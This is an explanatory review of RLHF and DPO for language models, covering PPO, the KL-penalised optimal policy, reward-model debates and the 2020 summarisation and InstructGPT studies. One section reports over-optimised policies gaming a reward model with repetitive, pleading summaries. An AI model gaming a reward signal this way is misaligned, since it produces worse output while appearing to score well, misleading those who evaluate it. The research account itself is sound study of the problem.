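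Writing answers takes a lot of computing, so PPO makes several updates from each batch, even though the policy changes with each update and the batch only shows how the old policy behaved. To reduce the risk, PPO removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction, typically 20%, from its value when the policy wrote the answer. If a token had a probability of 10%, the policy has no incentive to raise it above 12% or lower it below 8% until the next batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, policies trained with this limit averaged 0.82, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Policies trained without any limit or penalty averaged −0.39. The KL penalty, by contrast, discourages the policy from moving far from the SFT model over the whole of training.

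PPO takes a lot of computation and is awkward to run. In his textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert counts four large models: the policy, the reward model, the value model and a frozen copy of the starting model for the penalty. The summarisation study gave the value model its own parameters because updates to a shared network could partly destroy the policy early in training. Several later algorithms don't use a value model, including group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is popular for training models to reason. GRPO compares each answer with others that the policy wrote for the same prompt.

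### The best policy under the penalty

Whatever the algorithm, the objective has an exact solution. At the best policy, every answer must have the same penalised reward R. If one answer had a higher R than another, shifting a little probability towards it would raise the average. Calling the shared value c, and writing π_ref for the starting or reference model (here the SFT model), we get:

r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = c

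The answer is y, and the starred π is the best policy. Since c is the same for every answer to a prompt, it only serves to make the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the policy gives:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Under the best policy, the probability of each answer is its probability under the starting model multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a worse answer, with a reward of 0, 90% of the time and a better one, with a reward of 1, the other 10%. At β = 0.5, the factor for the better answer is e², or about 7.4. Its weight becomes 0.74, against 0.9 for the worse answer, so its share rises to about 45%. At β = 0.2, the factor is about 148 and the share is 94%.

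The best policy at β = 0.5 still gives the worse answer more than half the time. Always giving the better one would raise the penalty by more than the reward. Its average R would be −0.15, compared with 0.10 for an unchanged policy and 0.25 for the 45% policy.

The same formula shows how much depends on the starting model:

| Starting probability of the better answer | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.2 | Share at β = 0.1 |
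|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This objective reweights answers that the starting model can already produce. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Evidence can make an improbable answer much more probable, but an answer with a prior probability of zero stays at zero.

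In practice, a language model gives almost no text a probability of exactly zero, so "can already produce" is a matter of degree. Reweighting can also make a model much more likely to complete a long argument whose individual steps are already familiar to it. If a sound argument takes 50 steps and the starting model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole argument only 0.5% of the time. A one-point reward for completing it, at β = 0.2, would raise that to 43%.

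### Dropping the separate reward model

The formula gives the best policy for any reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used it in the opposite direction and solved for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + c

Any policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, which we can work out from how far the policy has moved from the reference model on each answer. The constant c would be hard to calculate, because it involves every possible answer to the prompt. But the loss for a comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, where c cancels. Putting these implied rewards into the reward model's loss gives:

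loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on this loss. It needs no separate reward model or value model, and the policy doesn't generate any answers during training.

When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both terms are 0, the implied chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. In the two-answer example at β = 0.5, raising the better answer's probability from 10% to 45% makes the terms 0.75 and −0.25. Their difference is 1, the same as between the true rewards, so the implied chance is again 73%. If judges choose the better answer 73% of the time, this policy minimizes DPO's average loss.

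Each DPO update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the model's implied ranking is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, a model's output could degenerate into nonsense. In their tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on summaries and dialogue.

### Answers that the starting model rarely gives

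The table above assumes that training finds the best policy, which is doubtful for rare answers. At β = 0.1, the probability of a one-in-a-million answer should rise to about 2%. But someone has to see the answer to prefer it, and the policy would need about a million attempts at that prompt to produce it once.

Repeating the process with the same scores only has the effect of lowering β. If developers take the improved policy as the new reference model and train it on those scores again, they multiply by the same factor twice. Two rounds at β = 0.5 therefore end where one round at β = 0.25 would, with the better answer at 86%. New comparisons can help, because once a 1% answer has become a 10% answer, it appears often enough for judges to compare it with variants that hardly ever appeared before, some of them better.

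Even then, success depends on which answers the model happens to generate. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proved that DPO can fail with only two possible answers, even when it keeps collecting comparisons of the model's latest answers. If the starting model gives the better answer too little probability, the model may never try it during training. At β = 0.01, the result allows this to go on for more than 130,000 rounds.

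Their remedy adds a term to the loss that lowers the probability of answers sampled from the starting model, so the policy tries others. They proved that this finds a nearly optimal policy under certain conditions, even if the starting model rarely gives good answers. In a small experiment, the method matched other versions of DPO with much less preference data. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) has the same aim. Its method estimates how often the policy has tried similar answers and rewards unfamiliar ones.

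How far this can take a model is still an open question. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that training on a fixed set of comparisons usually reshapes behaviour already within a model's reach, but that reinforcement learning with stronger guidance can open up lines of reasoning the model would hardly ever have found alone. However, exploration deliberately produces answers unlike those the reward model has seen, which the KL penalty was partly there to prevent, so it needs fresh judgements of those answers.

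### What comparisons contain that text does not

Training on demonstrations is still next-token prediction, which leaves out some of the information that a comparison records. More demonstrations would therefore not fully replace comparisons, even if comparisons are a small amount of data that adjusts behavior the model already has.

Human comparisons can reflect how much an error matters, which training on demonstrations doesn't take into account. Suppose a demonstration says "Astronauts landed on the moon in 1969." A model that gives "Astronauts" a probability of 10%, because "People" would be just as natural, receives a penalty of 2.3. A model that gives "1969" a probability of 10%, because it usually gets the year wrong, receives the same penalty. A human judge wouldn't mind "People" but would probably reject the wrong year. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* makes the same point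 about invented facts and synonyms, and adds that imitation teaches a model to copy the poorer demonstrations.

Rafailov and colleagues add that a model ought to know about a common misconception without repeating it as often as people do. Next-token prediction reproduces the misconception at its frequency in the training text, but training on a preference for the true answer can push it well below that.

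These weights are only as good as the judges, who in the medical example penalized a spelling mistake more than a dangerous error. A comparison also doesn't show where an answer went wrong. The reward model has to infer from many comparisons that the year was the problem, and it may instead learn to penalize something else the rejected answers had in common.

Comparisons also include examples of what not to do. Training on a demonstration makes one answer more likely and all the others less likely, without singling any out, whereas a rejected answer identifies a particular thing to avoid. The rejected answer doesn't specify a replacement, but the starting model has plenty of alternatives that can become more likely instead.

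Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested how much rejected answers help by comparing methods that only imitate preferred answers with methods, such as DPO and PPO, that also make bad answers less likely. The second group generally worked better, as did training on the model's own samples. The two benefits were additive, and both were largest when the best answers were unlikely under the starting model. When good answers were already common, imitating them could be enough. A developer with a strong base model and an easy task may therefore gain little from the rejected half of each pair.

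Finally, comparisons can use the model's own output. Someone writing a demonstration doesn't know which mistakes the model tends to make. A model trained only on human text also has to continue its own text when it writes, and a small mistake can lead it into a kind of passage that its training never covered. Judging the model's own output focuses the feedback on the mistakes it makes. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found evidence for this in reward models that were themselves large language models. Those trained on the policy's own answers were more useful than those trained on answers from a weaker or stronger model.

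### Whether a reward model can add anything

The last of these advantages faces a theoretical objection. All of the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from comparisons they have already made. The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that further processing can lose information about the source of the data but never add any. Sampling more answers and scoring them with the reward model creates no new human judgements, so it is hard to see why this would be worth doing when DPO can learn from the original comparisons directly.

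*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) made the objection precise by proving that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy under idealised conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, and training must also find the exact optimum. The proof holds for any amount of data.

They then tried to reproduce this equality in an experiment and couldn't. They trained models from the openly available Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT model and learned from the same comparisons. To rule out differences between PPO and DPO, they used DPO for both approaches and changed only the data. The offline version learned from the original human comparisons. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and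 DPO trained on the best and the worst.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline version's across different amounts of data. A round of online training with no new human judgements also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO. The comparisons must have contained useful information that offline DPO had not extracted.

Swamy and colleagues went through several possible reasons:

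- The online version might keep the policy closer to the reference model. But both versions used the same penalty.
- Extra samples might make the optimum easier to find, even if they add no information. But nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. But online training still improved the offline policy when all the comparisons came from a single model.
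- Reward models might cope better with unfamiliar answers. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which this explanation doesn't cover.

None of these tests is conclusive, and Swamy and colleagues say some of the factors probably contribute. Their own explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A simple rule, such as "mentions the main point and invents nothing", may be enough to judge a summary, but a policy that follows the rule has to make good choices at every token. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from less data. RLHF first learns the rule and then searches only among policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search all possible policies using the same few comparisons. On this account, the reward model narrows the search without adding information.

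If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In the first, summaries were only two words long, which left little to plan, and online training added about one percentage point. In the second, they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one that a person wrote. Anyone who could apply that measure from memory would already know the human summary and could copy it. Online training brought no improvement in this case.

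*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that the reward implied by a DPO-trained policy ranks answers less accurately than a separate reward model does. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that the difficulty of writing good answers doesn't explain this gap. They trained a small model with the DPO loss to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than a separate reward model, yet it couldn't produce a single correct route.

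DPO may handle new wording less well than a separate reward model does. It adjusts the probabilities of particular tokens, so what it learns about one answer may not carry over to another with the same meaning. In one experiment, both kinds of model learned to prefer a few sentences expressing agreement to a few expressing disagreement, and both ranked the original sentences perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still right every time, while the DPO version was right about 2% of the time. The gap was much smaller on ordinary chat data, and the DPO version did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

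This could also explain both cases where Swamy and colleagues saw the advantage disappear. Two words leave little room for paraphrase, and ROUGE-L counts matching words, so a reward tied to particular words is not a disadvantage in either case. To tell the explanations apart, an experiment would need a task where judging is easy, writing is hard and the wording hardly varies. The route task meets these conditions, but Razin and colleagues used it to measure how well models judged and did not test whether online training would have produced a better policy.

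The idea that the judge needs an advantage over the writer has more support, at least on hard problems. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* found that a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained nothing from a reward model of its own size but did gain from one with 32 billion. But in the summarisation experiments, the size of the reward model made little difference. This is probably because a small model can judge a summary of a Reddit post but can't distinguish a correct proof from one that only looks correct.

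The objection from information theory is right about the human judgements, but the reward model also draws on information from pretraining. It starts from a pretrained model, which already represents sentences with similar meanings in similar ways. That is why, in the experiment on agreement, a preference about eight sentences extended to paraphrases that nobody had compared. Part of the apparent contribution of preference data therefore comes from pretraining, and a better base model may learn more from the same comparisons.

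*Aletheia* (2026) gives some evidence of this from models trained to judge computer code. The models were tested on picking the best of several programs. At 1.5 billion parameters, those trained on a fixed set of comparisons with DPO, the simpler method, scored 23 points lower than those trained online with GRPO. At 14 billion parameters, the difference was under 7 points. Increasing model size made up for much of DPO's disadvantage, but online training scored higher at every size tested.

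## The 2020 summarisation study

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used comparisons to train a summariser that mostly copied whole sentences. Labellers, who were paid to judge the summaries, preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers judged quality differently. When picking the best of four summaries, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labellers only 46% of the time.

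OpenAI tried again a year later with larger models and much closer contact with the labellers. The resulting paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, was early evidence that human feedback can improve a model more than a large increase in size.

### Posts, summaries and labellers

Reddit users often end a long post with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a summary in a sentence or two. Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million posts that had one. They removed duplicates and kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens to limit the effect of length differences. This left 123,169 posts, of which they held back about 5% for testing. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships.

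One post came from a 20-year-old woman with two jobs. She had forgotten to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so she had no shifts that week. A base model with 6.7 billion parameters wrote that she had "royally screwed up" and didn't know what to do. A model of the same size that had learned to imitate Reddit summaries mentioned the schedule but said she was scheduled for the wrong week. The summary from the model trained with human feedback got the facts right and included the question of how she could redeem herself. The three summaries scored 2, 3 and 5 out of 7, and the woman's own summary scored 6.

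The study used three kinds of model. The base models were only pretrained, and their prompts included examples of good summaries. The supervised models, with up to 13 billion parameters, were also trained to imitate the Reddit users' own summaries. The feedback models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, each started as a supervised model and were then trained against a reward model of the same size, with a KL penalty.

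About 80 contractors did the labelling, according to OpenAI's blog post about the study, *learning to summarize with human feedback*. OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. A labeller first read each summary without the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss. The labeller then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. Researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, showed labellers where they disagreed with others, and dismissed those who did worst. The work took thousands of hours and produced 64,832 comparisons.

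On summaries from the small supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement. The four-point gap between labellers and researchers is within the margin of error, so the labellers seem to have understood the researchers' standard about as well as the researchers did. Agreement fell to about 65% on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same feedback model.

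Some of the remaining disagreement is about what matters most in a summary. Stiennon and colleagues picked out one difficult case, a post by a woman who dreaded shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary said she doubted whether to try on dresses at all, which she hadn't written. The other was accurate but missed the point. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. A reward model trained on such choices learns a compromise between accuracy and coverage that depends on who the labellers are.

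### Beating a model ten times larger

The main measure was the win rate against the reference summaries, which Reddit users had written for their own posts. The feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

The two figures come from separate comparisons against the same baseline. If judges behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the figures imply that people would prefer the small feedback model to the large supervised one about 67% of the time.

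Larger models still did better when trained with feedback. The feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70% of its comparisons with the references, nine points more than the smaller one. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced this pattern in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, training openly available Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters four times each. They trained their reward models on OpenAI's original comparisons and used GPT-3.5 as the judge, so they confirmed that the training works but did not collect new human opinions.

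Labellers also rated summaries on a 7-point scale for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback models did better than the supervised ones on all four, with the largest improvement in coverage. The larger feedback model still occasionally made things up, but its summaries got full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries.

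Longer summaries can cover more, and the labellers tended to prefer them. The feedback models learned to write close to the 48-token limit. To estimate the effect of length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted the labellers' choices from which models had written the summaries and the ratio of their lengths. With the lengths set equal, the predicted win rate for the larger feedback model was about 65%, down from about 70%. Length accounted for roughly a third of the gap between the feedback model and the supervised model at that size.

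This correction assumes that length has the same effect whoever wrote the summary. A simpler check, which sorted the summaries by length, gave the same result, with the larger feedback model beating the supervised one at every length. Most of the improvement therefore did not come from length, at least within the range of 24 to 48 tokens, which is much narrower than the range of chatbot answers.

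### From Reddit posts to news articles

If the feedback models had only learned what labellers like in a summary of a Reddit post, the improvement should shrink on other kinds of text. Stiennon and colleagues tested the models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which are more than twice as long as the posts and written very differently. The models had seen news in pretraining, but every comparison used to train them was between summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the average overall score out of 7.

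| Training | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, with examples in the prompt | 4.11 | 4.60 |
| Imitation of Reddit summaries | 4.26 | 4.41 |
| Human feedback on Reddit summaries | 4.86 | 5.25 |
| Imitation of news summaries | not reported | 5.40 |

The small feedback model again did better than larger models without feedback. Training models to imitate Reddit summaries seems to have done little to improve their news summaries. The larger model trained this way scored below the base model, although the base model had example summaries in its prompt. The larger feedback model came close to a model trained on news summaries, even though its summaries averaged 175 characters and the other model's averaged 300.

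So the model learned something about summarising from the comparisons that applied beyond Reddit. Its scores don't show that it was nearly as good as a journalist, because the human-written news summaries scored only 5.54, while copying the first three sentences of the article scored 6.23, higher than any model.

The labellers' preference for copied sentences over human summaries surprised the researchers, who had seen labellers reward copying in 2019. They went through 143 of the labellers' judgements and found 20 that rated the copied sentences at least three points above the human summary. In 13 of these, the human summary left out a key point, probably because news sites write their highlights for people who have already read the headline. In 10, it contained information that was not in the article. The labellers had good reasons for their preference this time, and the human summaries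 were a poor standard for comparison.

### What a larger model knows about quality

Stiennon and colleagues ran a fairly direct test of whether a large enough model learns what a good summary is from text alone. They took pairs of summaries written by the same model and checked which one a supervised model gave a higher probability. If imitation at a larger scale teaches a model about quality, a larger model's probabilities should match people's choices more often.

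The table shows how often each method picked the summary that a labeller preferred. The last column shows how often a second labeller did.

| Source of the summaries | Probability, 1.3B | Probability, 6.7B | Reward model, 1.3B | Reward model, 6.7B | Another labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, 1.3B | 58.7% | 61.9% | 65.8% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Supervised model, 6.7B | 54.5% | 54.3% | 67.5% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
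| Feedback model, 6.7B | 48.0% | 47.3% | 57.4% | 62.3% | 60.4% |
| News model, 6.7B | 45.7% | 47.6% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 66.9% |

Making the supervised model five times larger raised its agreement with labellers by about three points in the first row and two in the last, and made almost no difference in the other two rows. On summaries from the feedback model, both sizes did slightly worse than chance. The reward models improved with size in every row, and the larger one predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller could.

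The reward models began as copies of the supervised models, so the difference between them comes from training on human comparisons. The larger model evidently contained more information useful for judging summaries, but this barely affected the probabilities it assigned to them, which reflect how likely a Reddit user would be to write a summary rather than how good it is.

The test is flawed, however, because each extra token lowers the probability of a text, so the method favours shorter summaries. On the Reddit posts it picked the longer summary only 26% to 30% of the time, whereas labellers chose the longer one slightly more often than not. Probabilities adjusted for length might have agreed with people better. The researchers also didn't ask a model directly which summary was better, as developers now do when they collect AI feedback. The result shows that a model can imitate text more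 accurately without judging summaries better, but it doesn't show that a large model trained without human comparisons would be unable to judge them.

#### The exchange rate between size and comparisons

In a second experiment, Stiennon and colleagues tested how model size and the amount of data affected the reward model's accuracy. They trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8.

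Doubling the reward model's size therefore improved it about as much as 1.6 doublings of the data, or roughly three times as many comparisons. A team with 64,000 comparisons and a 3-billion-parameter reward model could expect about the same improvement from moving to 6 billion parameters as from collecting another 130,000 comparisons. Given how many hours the first 64,000 took, the larger model could easily be cheaper.

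This is good evidence for scaling only as an addition to preference data. Every reward model in the experiment was trained on at least 8,000 comparisons, so the exchange rate applies to comparisons beyond that number, not to training without any. It also concerns how well a reward model predicts labellers' choices, which is not quite the same as how good the resulting summaries are. Gains in prediction can't continue indefinitely, because labellers disagree with each other more than a quarter of the time and no reward model can predict both sides of a disagreement.

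### Too much of a good score

The larger reward model was sensitive to small but important changes in a summary. It scored the original above a version with the people's roles swapped 97% of the time. It scored summaries that labellers had edited to improve them above the originals 83% of the time, nearly as often as other people preferred the edited versions (84%).

The reward model also had odd weaknesses in judging length and repetition. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. The model scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time. The smaller reward model did so 85% of the time, so the larger model was not better on every test.

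Stiennon and colleagues tested how much harm such weaknesses could do by training a series of policies against an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, using weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the references.

At first, weakening the penalty improved the summaries. As it weakened further, their predicted reward kept rising, but labellers liked them less and less. Eventually a higher score meant a worse summary. OpenAI reported that the best policies had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of the reference summaries, so further optimisation stopped helping at roughly the point where few human-written examples scored as high.

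The KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point. It is the logarithm used in the penalty, averaged over the policy's own summaries. It was 18 and 14 for the study's two main feedback models, and 250 for one of the over-optimised policies. That policy's summary of a post by a man of 28 who wondered if he was too old to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". A complaint about negative effects on his fitness followed, and the summary ended with a rude plea to change the policy.

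The over-optimised summarisation model wrote almost the same summary for posts about a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and a roommate who was pocketing rent. It always described someone as stubborn and the effects as negative, and it nearly always ended by begging for help. The begging probably arose because most of the posts asked for advice, so a good summary often ended with a question. In a separate test on a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice, a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters usually scored a summary higher if someone added "What should I do?" to the end.

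Hardly anyone reading these summaries would think they were good, so this kind of failure is easy to catch. But it shows that the improvement from 43% to 61% depended on stopping in time, which required people to look at the summaries again after training.

The same problem occurs with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human summary. Stiennon and colleagues also had the small supervised model write up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score, which requires no further training of the policy. They did this with their reward models and with ROUGE. Quality peaked earlier with ROUGE, and at a much lower level. The human comparisons had produced an imperfect target, but a much better one than ROUGE, which most summarisation research used at the time.

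### What the larger model was imitating

The larger model had a disadvantage that adding parameters could not remove, so the main result does not establish that feedback on 64,000 pairs of summaries improves a model more than a tenfold increase in parameters would. OpenAI came close to making this claim when it called its procedure more cost-effective than scaling up for training good models on specific tasks.

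The large supervised model was trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries, and the test measured how often it beat those same summaries. A perfect imitator would win 50% of the time, and this model already won 43%. Always picking the most probable token, as the researchers did in their tests, may help a model avoid individual users' carelessness and do a little better than 50%. But even a model a hundred times larger would still have been trained to imitate the same summaries.

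The Reddit users who wrote the reference summaries put little effort into them, and labellers gave the summaries full marks less than a quarter of the time. Rohin Shah pointed out in *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), a discussion of the study on the forum LessWrong, that the references vary in quality, so beating them doesn't make a model superhuman. Their low quality also makes it easier for another training signal to improve on them.

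A fair comparison would need a supervised model trained on summaries that the same labellers had spent the same thousands of hours writing. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this, but found collecting those summaries prohibitively expensive. Their feedback models therefore had two advantages over the supervised ones. They learned from comparisons, and they learned from people who had been carefully trained to recognise a good summary. The study can't show how much each advantage contributed.

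The study also can't separate the effect of the comparisons from that of the training method. nostalgebraist, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, argued that it combined two nearly unrelated ideas: collecting people's preferences, and using reinforcement learning to improve a summary as a whole instead of token by token. Either could have produced some of the improvement. Researchers could test this by using the labellers' judgements in ordinary imitation learning, for instance by training a model only on the summaries they preferred.

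The same commenter worried that the labellers who judged the final models had apparently also supplied the training comparisons. A model trained on someone's taste will naturally please that person more than one that wasn't. The labellers' high agreement with researchers partly answers this objection, since their taste was not merely their own. But the taste they shared was OpenAI's, and the supervised models had no chance to learn that either.

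### Paying for demonstrations instead

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) partly fills this gap. It divided a fixed number of training examples between demonstrations and comparisons, training models of up to 8 billion parameters with DPO. One of its four tasks used the Reddit data. With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, shifting towards comparisons improved results. On the summaries, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

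On this task, the demonstrations were again summaries by Reddit users, while the comparisons came from OpenAI's trained labellers. The difference in quality that complicated the 2020 result therefore also complicates this apparently clear win for comparisons.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, dealt with it properly. This was largely the same team, now working on novels, and the researchers said openly that the earlier study had left the question unanswered. They had the same trained labellers write demonstrations and make comparisons, all for short passages from books. They then trained models of 6 billion parameters on different mixtures:

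| Human data | Result |
|---|---|
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | About as good as 10,000 demonstrations |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | Significantly better than 20,000 demonstrations |

A comparison also took a third as long to make as a demonstration, so each mixture needed about a third less of the labellers' time than the demonstrations it was tested against. Even where the two kinds of data were equally useful per item, comparisons were more useful per hour of labelling.

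The models first learned from thousands of good demonstrations, and comparisons did clearly better only once further demonstrations were bringing little improvement. Wu and colleagues concluded that comparisons are more efficient once a model has passed a certain level of quality. This supports the 2020 study's explanation of its own result, since its supervised models had seen over 100,000 summaries and were probably well past the point where more would help. It does not support the tenfold figure, because the experiment with passages used only one model size. The experiment shows that comparisons can beat good demonstrations, but not how much larger a model trained on good demonstrations would have to be to do as well.

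## The 2022 instruction-following study

The summarisation studies trained models for a single task. Customers of a general-purpose model ask for stories, adverts, translations and shopping lists, often with no source text to check the result against. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 and tested whether the same kind of training would work on all of these tasks at once.

### Prompts, contractors and models

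Most of the customer prompts in the study came from the Playground, a web page for trying out prompts that was part of OpenAI's paid API for GPT-3. The users were trying an earlier model trained only on demonstrations, and OpenAI had notified them that it might train future models on what they typed. Almost half the prompts asked for new text, such as a story in which a bear makes friends with a seal. About 12% were general questions, 11% asked for ideas and only 4% asked for a summary. Over 96% of the data was in English.

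About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the demonstrations, ranked the models' answers and later judged the finished models. OpenAI selected them partly for how well they recognised sensitive text and how often their rankings matched those of its researchers. They agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as the researchers in the summarisation study had, although their tasks were much more varied.

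The three stages of training used different sets of prompts:

| Stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Contractors had to write most of the early prompts because GPT-3's customers rarely gave plain instructions. The customers had learned to phrase requests as text for the model to continue.

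The policies had 1.3, 6 or 175 billion parameters. A single reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the answers of all three, because training one with 175 billion took a lot of compute and was sometimes unstable. The smallest policy learned from a reward model more than four times its size. "InstructGPT" refers to the final version, PPO-ptx, which mixed in ordinary pretraining.

### How much each step added

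At each model size, Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a series of simpler alternatives. The simplest was GPT-3 given only the customer's prompt. The next was GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, a passage placed before the customer's prompt that shows instructions being followed. Two researchers each spent an hour writing their two best passages, and the team used the one whose answers the reward model scored highest. The SFT model came next, followed by PPO with and without the pretraining mix.

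Labellers liked the PPO models most, followed by the SFT model, prompted GPT-3 and plain GPT-3. The pretraining mix made little difference to their preferences. The table shows how often they preferred InstructGPT to each comparison model at 175 billion parameters.

| Rival | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| SFT model | 73 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
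| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

The win rate over the SFT model comes closest to measuring what preference data added, because the two models had the same size and pretraining and had both learned from the contractors' demonstrations. The 85% win rate over plain GPT-3 is more impressive but is a less direct measure of that effect. On the log-odds scale that reward models use, GPT-3 trailed by 1.7 points on its own and by 0.9 with the few-shot prompt, so a prompt that took a few hours to write removed about half the deficit.

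FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labellers rated two models, each trained on about a million examples from one of these collections, no higher than prompted GPT-3 and below the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to the choice of tasks. Academic collections favour classification and question answering because software can score them easily, but these tasks made up about 18% of what customers wanted.

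#### Where the hundredfold result comes from

The smallest InstructGPT model beat the largest GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given the few-shot prompt. How much of this result is due to preference data depends on whether the smallest SFT model could already beat GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues compared each of these models with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, but not with each other.

Estimating the missing comparison from the published win rates is risky. InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73% of the time and the FLAN model 78% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those rates imply that the FLAN model should have beaten the SFT model 44% of the time, but it won only 30% of their comparisons.

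Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) offer some indirect evidence in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimate how much extra pretraining compute would have brought the same improvement that the study found. They put demonstrations as equivalent to more than a 30-fold increase, and RLHF to more than a further 130-fold increase. Both figures are minimums because the method finds a small model with the extra training that outperforms a larger one without it.

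The two multiples closely match the ratios between the model sizes. The largest GPT-3 has 29 times as many parameters as the middle one and 135 times as many as the smallest. The first multiple therefore probably means that the 6-billion-parameter SFT model outperformed the largest GPT-3. If the 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model had clearly done so too, the estimate should have been about 130. If so, demonstrations could make up for a 30-fold difference in size, and the small model needed preference data to make up the rest. But this interpretation is uncertain, because the estimate would also fit a small SFT model that beat plain GPT-3 and lost to prompted GPT-3.

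By the same reasoning, the second multiple suggests that the smallest InstructGPT model outperformed the largest SFT model. That would be better evidence for preference data than the famous comparison, because both models had learned from demonstrations but only the smaller one had also learned from preferences.

Davidson and colleagues multiplied the two figures and credited the whole procedure with a more than 3,900-fold gain in following instructions. This is harder to accept, because nobody had trained a GPT-3 with 30 times 175 billion parameters. The larger GPT-3 models were also trained on no more text than the smaller ones, which makes scaling look less effective than it could have been. The figure applies only to following instructions, and Davidson and colleagues found no gain on many standard language tests.

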